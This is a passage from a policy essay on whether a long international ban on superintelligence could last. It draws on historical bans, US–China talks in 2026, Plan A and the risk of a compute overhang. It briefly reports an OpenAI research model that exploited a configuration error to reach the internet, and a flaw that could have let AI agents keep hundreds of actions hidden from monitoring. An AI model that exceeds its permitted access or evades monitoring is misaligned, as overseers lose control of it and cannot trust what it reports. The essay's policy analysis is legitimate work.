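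The ban on heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, has a worse record. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was born later. China's rules already prohibited such editing but set no clear criminal penalty. His team forged an ethics approval, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans did not report him. A Chinese court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made heritable gene editing a specific crime.

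Scientists almost universally condemned He Jiankui, and no one has announced another birth from an edited embryo. But his small team broke the ban within about six years of the invention of the CRISPR editing method, using equipment common in biology laboratories. Demand for embryo editing may also grow. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to research it, although since 2015 Congress has blocked US regulators from considering clinical trials.

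### Encryption exports

Encryption is the only one of these technologies that is mainly software, and its controls failed most completely. For most of the Cold War, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In the early 1990s, companies could easily export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in eight days using around 120 workstations. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, but in 1998 campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found one in 56 hours. The permitted key length stayed the same while keys of that length stopped protecting data, much as a fixed FLOP limit would weaken as methods improve.

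People also evaded the rules. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a strong encryption program that soon spread abroad. US prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. Because the rules didn't cover printed books, his supporters later exported the program's source code on paper and scanned it in Europe. A 1999 survey found 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, so American companies were losing customers while foreigners still got strong encryption.

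In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most encryption products of any strength after a review. Some paperwork and bans on sales to sanctioned countries remain. The controls had worked fairly well for decades while most customers were governments and banks, but they collapsed within about ten years once ordinary people needed encryption to shop online. They also did lasting damage, because researchers found in 2015 that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, weak keys.

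This precedent should worry supporters of AI restrictions most, because it shows what can happen to restrictions on software that has a large market and foreign competitors. It is less relevant to limits on hardware, because anyone could run encryption on an ordinary computer, whereas training a leading AI model still takes thousands of specialised chips.

### What nuclear controls allow: laser enrichment

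A cheap new method of enriching uranium would make bombs easier to build, much as a better algorithm would make powerful AI easier to train. Uranium enrichment is therefore a good test of the claim that nuclear controls show algorithm research can be curbed.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind needed for a bomb, and weapons designers prefer around 90%. Uranium-235 absorbs slightly different colours of light from the rest, so a finely tuned laser can excite only the uranium-235, which a machine can then separate.

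International rules largely support the objection that basic research on laser enrichment is open. Under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a country must declare research on developing an enrichment process, even if the researchers use no uranium. But the Protocol explicitly exempts theoretical and basic scientific research. The IAEA cannot ban either kind of research. Stricter controls come from national secrecy laws and export rules.

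In 2000, for example, scientists at a South Korean state institute used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77%. The government disclosed this in 2004, after adopting the Protocol. South Korea had broken its inspection agreement by not reporting the uranium and the enrichment, but the laser research itself wasn't a violation.

The United States has gone further with one commercial method, SILEX, which an Australian company developed. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of SILEX, reportedly the first time the department had used its nuclear secrecy powers on privately funded technology. American regulators still licensed a SILEX plant in 2012, but nobody built it. The government wanted to control who could use the method but did not object to someone making it work.

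#### The centrifuge got through

The gas centrifuge, an older method of enriching uranium, is more direct evidence against the claim. The first American bombs relied on enormous enrichment plants that used huge amounts of electricity. Centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed, fit inside ordinary-looking buildings and need roughly a fiftieth of the electricity of gaseous diffusion, long the dominant method. Western governments began to classify centrifuge research in 1960, but companies kept improving the machines for the nuclear power industry. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took designs to Pakistan. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

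Nuclear controls therefore failed to prevent a fiftyfold gain in enrichment efficiency or to confine it to a few allies. They survived because they never relied only on enrichment being difficult. A bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which requires processing at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, even if no uranium-235 is lost. Inspectors can look for the natural uranium, the specialised parts and the enriched material.

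In AI, chips are the equivalent of both the uranium and the enrichment plant in a nuclear programme. Inspectors can look for the chips if a new algorithm still needs thousands of them, but they have nothing comparably large to look for if it runs on a few ordinary computers.

The step from discovery to use is also shorter in AI. Going from South Korea's 0.2 grams to 25 kilograms would take a 125,000-fold increase in output and years of engineering. A training method that works in a small experiment is already a program, and anyone with enough chips can try it on a larger model without building a new factory, though many such methods fail at a larger scale.

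The nuclear comparison suggests that governments can often keep a working method out of public hands and deter companies from developing one without permission, but it gives little evidence that they can stop a whole field from getting more efficient. To do that, an AI regime would have to restrict research at a much earlier stage than nuclear rules do, and it would have less chance of catching the results later.

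### Which bans last

The table compares the longer-running cases on five features that might make a ban last. The ratings are judgements, and some could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Technology | Visible inputs | Few suppliers | Military or commercial value | Stigma | Substitutes | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | High | Strong | Some, such as protection by an ally | Slow spread, to nine countries |
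| Chemical weapons | Partly | No | Fairly low | Strong | Yes, conventional weapons | Declared stocks gone, occasional use |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Fairly low | Strong | Yes, including nuclear weapons | Treaty intact despite a huge breach |
| Human cloning | No | No | Low | Strong | Yes, other fertility treatment | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | No | No | Low, but perhaps rising | Strong | Usually, embryo screening | Three known children |
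| Strong encryption | No | No | High | None | No | Controls largely abandoned |
| AI development | Yes, for large projects | Yes, for now | Very high | Weak | Some | No ban yet |

A ban is easier to enforce when the technology depends on visible inputs and has few suppliers. Fewer people want to break the ban when the technology has little value, carries a stigma or has good substitutes. The cloning ban has held without inspectors because hardly anyone wants to clone a person. Many governments have wanted nuclear weapons, but the materials are hard to get and hard to hide. Controls on encryption were hard to enforce, and many people wanted to break them.

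AI development resembles nuclear weapons in its inputs and encryption in its value. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the world's AI chips would have cost about $450 billion, which suggests that companies expect large returns from them. Militaries and intelligence agencies want AI too. A regime would therefore have to depend mainly on controlling hardware. Each improvement in methods would make that harder, and AI development could gradually come to resemble encryption on all five features.

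Substitutes could make a ban somewhat easier to sustain. Most proposals would leave people with existing models and specialised systems, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, which could provide some of the benefits they want from more advanced AI. In 1973 American officials expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied about 20%, partly because of stricter regulation, rising costs and public opposition. The country could tolerate the shortfall because it had coal and gas. But specialised systems would not reassure a government that thought its rival was building superintelligence.

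The value of a banned technology can also change after the ban begins. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had given up anti-personnel landmines under a 1997 treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they decided they might need them, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025, which SIPRI describes as the first withdrawal from a humanitarian arms control treaty. Even these stable democracies left, openly and under the exit rules, when their security seemed to depend on it.

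### How far history can guide us

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, especially since several features tend to occur together. For example, stigma may help a ban last, but weapons that armies find useless are also easier to stigmatize.

Well-known cases may also make restraint look rarer than it is, because wars and broken treaties are memorable, while a technology that nobody built may be recorded only in an archive. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and few people have heard of it because nobody made it. But some unbuilt projects were probably impractical, and abandoning those doesn't show that a government could resist building a useful weapon.

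Japan's supposed rejection of guns is a famous example of this problem. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how Japan adopted firearms in the sixteenth century and then largely returned to swords for more than 200 years. Later historians point out that domains kept large stocks of guns and that many farmers used them to scare off animals. The government restricted gun-making, but the long peace after the early seventeenth century also left armies with little need for new weapons.

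Historical evidence about very long bans is also limited, because most of the bans discussed here have lasted about 50 years or less. The Geneva Protocol is more than 100 years old, but it originally restricted only the use of weapons, and several countries broke it.

Finally, past bans could survive failures that an AI regime might not. Four countries have built their first nuclear weapons in the 56 years since the NPT took effect, an average of one every 14 years, and most people still consider the treaty a success. If forbidden superintelligence projects succeeded at that rate, there would be about a 12% chance that none succeeded in 30 years. If we count only North Korea, the one treaty member among the four, the chance rises to about 59%. Nobody knows whether AI projects would succeed more or less often than this, but a regime as effective as nuclear non-proliferation could still fail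 to prevent superintelligence.

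## Why would governments join, and why would they stay?

By late 2026 the United States and China had begun to discuss the dangers of AI, but neither had agreed to limit research. A lasting regime would need both governments to want limits at the same time, and to keep wanting them after the leaders who signed the agreement left office.

### Where politics stood in late 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*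 (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about them.

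Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He might therefore accept some testing requirements, but he has given no sign that he would accept a cap or a slowdown. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

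The only outright stop came from a company. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models, had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause shows that a company will stop for a specific fault it knows how to fix. Stopping for years over an unsolved problem while competitors carried on would be a much greater sacrifice.

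| Measure | What it does | Does it restrict capabilities research? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Governments share testing methods and warnings | No |
| Understanding on military AI | Keeps humans involved in major military action | No, it concerns only how armies use AI |
| "Joint guardrails" | Nothing specific yet | No |
| White House accord with AI companies | Companies make voluntary safety promises | No |
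| July letter from more than 1,300 AI company employees | Warns that automated AI research is close | No |
| US chip export controls | Limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent | Indirectly, and only in China |
| OpenAI's pause | Stopped the company's own most advanced training | Yes, for 11 days and by its own choice |

### What would bring governments in

A government would compare a deal with its prospects in an unrestricted race. Suppose it scores winning the race at +100, losing it at −100, a catastrophe that ruins everyone at −1,000 and a deal at 0. Let x be the chance of catastrophe and q the government's chance of winning if there is none. The race is then worth

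(1 − x) × (100q − 100(1 − q)) − 1,000x.

A government that expects to lose prefers the deal even if it sees no danger, and one with an even chance of winning prefers it if it sees any danger at all. A government with an 80% chance of winning prefers the deal only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 6%. If it considers catastrophe only twice as bad as losing, that threshold rises to 23%. The scores are invented, but they show why the leading country is harder to persuade and why its view of the danger matters so much.

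American officials talk as if they expect to win the AI race with China. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and he told CNBC that US laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

China may be confident too. A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates that the United States leads in AI models by about eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The critic doubts that a rising power would decide within a few years that it needed one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid ruin. One of Plan A's authors replied that the country falling behind will usually want a deal more, so the United States would have a stronger reason to sign if China caught up. Both points are reasonable, but together they suggest that the two countries might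 want a deal in different years. The talks would also fail if each country thought it had an 80% chance of winning, even though both estimates couldn't be right.

A deal needs only a few signatories to start. *Introducing Plan A* argues that every company that can design or make AI chips is in the United States, in China or in a country that depends heavily on one of them. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each member would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, so a government would give up less of its independence by joining. But the agreement would end if either the United States or China left, because it relies on both.

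### What would pull members out

The military reasons for leaving would be strongest in a crisis. A government that accepted limits when tensions were low might want to abandon them during a confrontation over Taiwan, just as several of Russia's neighbours withdrew from the treaty banning landmines after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Countries would feel the lost growth sooner. On 20 November a sell-off in AI shares pulled the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, down 3.7%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). A law that halted AI development would presumably frighten investors much more. In the example above, if the leading country lost 20 points through lower growth under the deal, the risk of catastrophe needed to justify joining would rise from about 6% to 7.5%.

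Elections would reopen the question of whether to stay every few years. A deal that ran from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and a thirty-year deal would have to survive at least seven. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump would now find it harder to keep his promises. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected more retaliation between the two countries once the new Congress met in January. China has had the same president since 2013, so its policy may change less often, but his successor could change it substantially.

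A divided government is also hard to bargain with. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has wanted a harder line. Guo thinks talks on AI safety have become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips that allegedly went to China, partly because Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to".

#### Fading fear

If a ban works, people may come to think it was unnecessary. Suppose the leading country will join only if its leaders put the risk of catastrophe above 6%, and it joins because they put it at 10%. After ten calm years they lower their estimate to 5% and leave. That would be a mistake, because if nobody has built a superintelligence, calm years are almost no evidence of how dangerous one would be. But voters who have lived with slower growth because of the ban may find the calm more convincing than this argument.

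A visible accident would have the opposite effect. Trump announced the joint guardrails after a series of technology outages disrupted flights, email and banking and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Fear fades after an accident, so governments that wanted a long agreement would have to quickly pass laws that were harder to repeal.

#### Lobbying

AI companies would push for looser limits because they would have much to gain from them, while the benefit of strict limits is spread thinly over everybody. How long the companies could keep up the pressure depends on the type of regime. A halt like MIRI's would probably provoke the fiercest opposition at the start, but the leading laboratories would then shrink and have less money to spend on politics. Plan A would let them keep growing, so by 2035, when its pause would begin, they might be among the richest companies in history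 and able to resist it. Some companies would support the rules, since licences that are hard to get protect existing holders from new competitors.

### What would hold members in

The prospect of a renewed race might deter some cheating. It would also discourage a government from leaving openly if it expected to lose that race. This reason to stay weakens if one country pulls ahead during the agreement, for example by building a much larger chip industry.

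Economic pressure has recently held a different US–China arrangement together. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded the next month with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then suspended their measures under a truce, which they later extended to 10 January 2027.

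Each country can evidently hurt the other enough to make both stop. But neither can reserve its strongest threats for AI. China might restrict rare earths again over tariffs or the Match Act, the American bill on chipmaking tools. A country already under sanctions for other reasons would also have less to lose by breaking an AI agreement. And the truce has lasted only about a year, under two leaders who both wanted it.

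Sharing the benefits could give ordinary voters a reason to support the regime. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that under Plan A, governments would auction permits for scarce computing and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Repealing the permit system would then take money from every household. But the dividend could also weaken the limits, because politicians could promise to raise payments by selling more permits. Paying the dividend from a fund built up over many years would reduce that temptation.

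### Stigma

In the 2026 online discussion about how soon a laptop could train a superintelligence, the main defender of a long ban gave much of the credit to social stigma. The argument runs as follows:

1. Stigma affects which careers talented people choose and which companies investors will fund.
2. Without it, money keeps flowing into AI, and that money stops governments from regulating.
3. A world that had managed to adopt nuclear-style controls would probably have a strong stigma already. The stigma would do most of the work of keeping investment low, and the rules would help.
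4. While both lasted, few people would attempt the research, so governments could contain it for a very long time without intrusive policing.

The same person expects little stigma to develop by default, and thinks that if it does, the stigma and the rules will probably break at some point. The world would then have less time than when the ban began, because other sciences would have advanced during the ban. The claim that a ban could hold for a century is therefore conditional on people continuing to support it. It's a good answer to those who think only a police state could enforce a long ban, but it isn't a prediction that the ban would last.

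A critic in the discussion accepted that stigma would reduce the policing needed to stop independent research, but had only recently seen anyone rely on it so heavily in a plan for a pause. It is unclear how such a stigma would start. In November 2026, investors were still eager enough for Anthropic to go public. Voters in both parties opposed unlimited construction of data centres, but KJZZ attributes local criticism to noise and environmental damage, so those critics may not object to the research done inside.

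Most proposals would also let people keep using existing AI, and it's hard to make people ashamed of improving something they use at work every day. Human cloning suggests a way around this. Most people accept fertility treatment and condemn cloning, though both involve work with embryos. They might likewise learn to accept chatbots and condemn attempts to build superintelligence, although cloning was easier to condemn because it had almost no customers.

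Stigma works best on people who need outside approval. A graduate student has to find a supervisor, a journal and an employer, any of whom might refuse. A secret military laboratory can supply all three, and its staff may think of themselves as patriots, so stigma, like a legal ban, is weak against secret military research.

### If the ban collapses

A ban that failed after ten years could leave a large overhang of unused chips, data and untested ideas. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this overhang to dry wood that makes a later fire spread faster.

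Plan A has an especially large overhang because it lets compute keep growing. According to its critic, the plan's caps would allow up to 100 billion H100-equivalents for one class of work, about 500 times the world's stock at the start of 2029 in the scenario. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, researchers who suddenly gained unrestricted use of 500 times as many chips would work about 22 times as fast and complete two years of research in about a month.

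Whether this makes a failed ban worse than no ban depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. Forethought contrasts two views. If rapid AI progress already has a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't add much risk. But if the risk of extinction is only 10%, and a shortage of compute would normally keep AI systems from improving themselves very quickly, a large overhang could cause a sudden acceleration that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

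A simple inequality shows how much turns on this. Let r be the risk without a ban, a the risk if the ban lasts long enough to do its job, b the risk if it collapses, and s the chance that it lasts. The ban lowers the total risk if

s × a + (1 − s) × b < r.

An optimist might put r at 10%, a at 2% and b at 20%, and would support a ban only if it had a better than 56% chance of lasting. A pessimist might put r at 99%, a at 50% and b at 100%, and would support a ban with a 3% chance of lasting. So people who agree on how likely a ban is to last can still disagree about whether to try one.

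The main reply to the overhang argument is that safety research continues during the ban. When the ban collapsed, developers might know far more about alignment than they would have without it, which could make b lower than r despite the extra chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reads Plan A this way, inferring that its creators expect the treaty to fall apart eventually and so value a slowdown only as far as it lets alignment research get ahead of other AI research.

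Other proposals would avoid accumulating chips. Plan A* restricts their supply, and *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes eliminating advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, so that countries would have to rebuild an industry before they could race. But limiting chips would not stop researchers from developing new ideas. Those who spent a decade on neuroscience or pure mathematics could return to AI with better methods, even if none of them had broken the law.

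### Plan A's answer: chips that a rival can destroy

Plan A acknowledges the overhang and proposes making the growth in chips reversible. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the computing capacity that the other had added since signing. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

Forethought suggests two methods, which governments could combine. In the first, new American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. In the second, each government would put new data centres where its rival could destroy them without starting a war. In Forethought's example, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, which borders China. An attack there would hit American property but not American soil, and would kill few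 Americans if the sites employed few of them.

Plan A would need an American president to deliberately accept the risk that China could take American companies' data centres abroad. Trump is moving in the opposite direction. In November 2026 he threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, because he thought China would take them.

The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan thinks leaders in both countries would refuse, because they would be giving a rival definite power over them, which it could use for other reasons, to guard against an uncertain danger from superintelligence. For example, if the American economy produced 100 and the Chinese economy 80, and losing all AI chips reduced American output by 20% and Chinese output by 10%, they would produce 80 and 72 if both countries lost their chips. Both would be poorer, but China would have risen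 from 80% of American output to 90%, and a Chinese government that cared mostly about relative power might count that as a gain. The critic also imagines Chinese officials worrying that an unstable American president would use the switch on impulse.

The method has two further problems. Chips typically wear out within a few years, so ten years into the deal, nearly all the chips in use would have been made since it began. Destroying them would leave hospitals, banks and factories with much less computing than they had at the start, and a government might hesitate to do this over a moderate violation. The chip factories would also survive unless the plan disabled them too. If the stock of chips had been doubling every year, these factories would have made half of it in the last year and could replace that half in another year.

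Destroying chips would still prevent the worst kind of collapse, in which a country breaks the deal and uses a vast stock of chips the same week. This would leave months or a year for diplomacy. But destroying chips couldn't undo any discoveries, and since Plan A publishes most research, every country would have them.

### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor each other and how they could retaliate, but it has hardly any procedure for settling disagreements short of retaliation. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while people are using it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who shout at each other and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. Under the plan, governments would generally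 ban whatever most countries consider unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

The critic objects that treaties exist to replace this kind of contest with something narrower and more predictable. Two governments would want to know what happens when they disagree before making their economies vulnerable. The critic suspects that a procedure for settling disputes was left out because one that suited the United States would usually be unacceptable to China. There is also little reason to expect the more powerful side to be right about safety.

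One of Plan A's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the current situation even if governments had to handle every dispute case by case.

The critic offers the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as a model, but that system's history partly supports the author. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Formal procedures help while the most powerful members accept them. They may still be worth having for the many disputes that neither president cares much about.

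#### Ambiguous evidence

Nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal. Radar stations in places such as Greenland and Siberia can detect missiles, and each side knows that the other can see a launch. One critic asks how well deterrence would work if the only warning came from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Signs of a dangerous AI project, such as an unexplained jump in a model's abilities, are much more like that kind of warning than a radar detection, because experts could disagree about what they mean.

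The rule for combining expert opinions would then matter a great deal. Suppose the United States and China each have a panel that recognises 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases. If the panels make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Real dangers caught | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either panel objects | 96% | 19% |
| Act only if both object | 64% | 1% |

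The first rule suits mild steps, such as suspending one training run for a month, while the second suits drastic ones, such as shutting down a country's data centres. In practice, the panels would not be independent, because each would face pressure to excuse its own country's companies. Adding experts from other countries might help if the United States and China allowed them to break a tie.

#### Changing the limits

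Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock between the two governments leaves an outdated limit in place. The agreement could instead cut the training limit by a set fraction each year unless both countries voted to keep it. If the cuts matched a threefold yearly improvement in methods, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. The regime would then stay strict during a deadlock, but a government that opposed the cuts could no longer block them from inside, which would give it a reason to leave. As a compromise, a technical body could set the fraction based on measurements of how fast methods were improving, within a range that both governments had approved in advance.

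### How would a ban end?

A ban with no conditions for ending would probably end when political support ran out, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problem. Existing proposals suggest conditions such as broad scientific consensus or years of success in alignment, but leave open who would judge the evidence and what would count as enough.

A government with a valuable AI industry would be tempted to approve its own work, and OpenAI's pause is a small example of this difficulty. The company itself decided when its systems were safe enough to resume training. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let AI agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed all the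 flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Regular reviews would also give a panel repeated chances to wrongly declare superintelligence safe. If the chance of that error were 5% each year, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 years would be 64%, and one would be enough to end the ban. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring two approvals several years apart, or by having each approval permit only one small, supervised step. Either precaution would delay the benefits of superintelligence if the panel was right.

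Supporters of a long halt also disagree about what they are waiting for. One commenter on Plan A thinks alignment may be so hard that people should first find ways to raise human intelligence, then leave the decision to wiser successors. One of Plan A's authors thinks it very unlikely that the whole population's intelligence could rise by three standard deviations (45 IQ points), even if a strict ban lasted 60 years. But he thinks the world could become readier in other ways within a few decades. For example, reliable lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy might become common, and people might come to expect developers to prove that a system is safe before building it.

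Governments could test for some of these conditions, such as whether lie detectors worked. But people with excellent lie detectors might still not know how to align a superintelligence, so an agreement that ended automatically when such conditions were met could end too soon.
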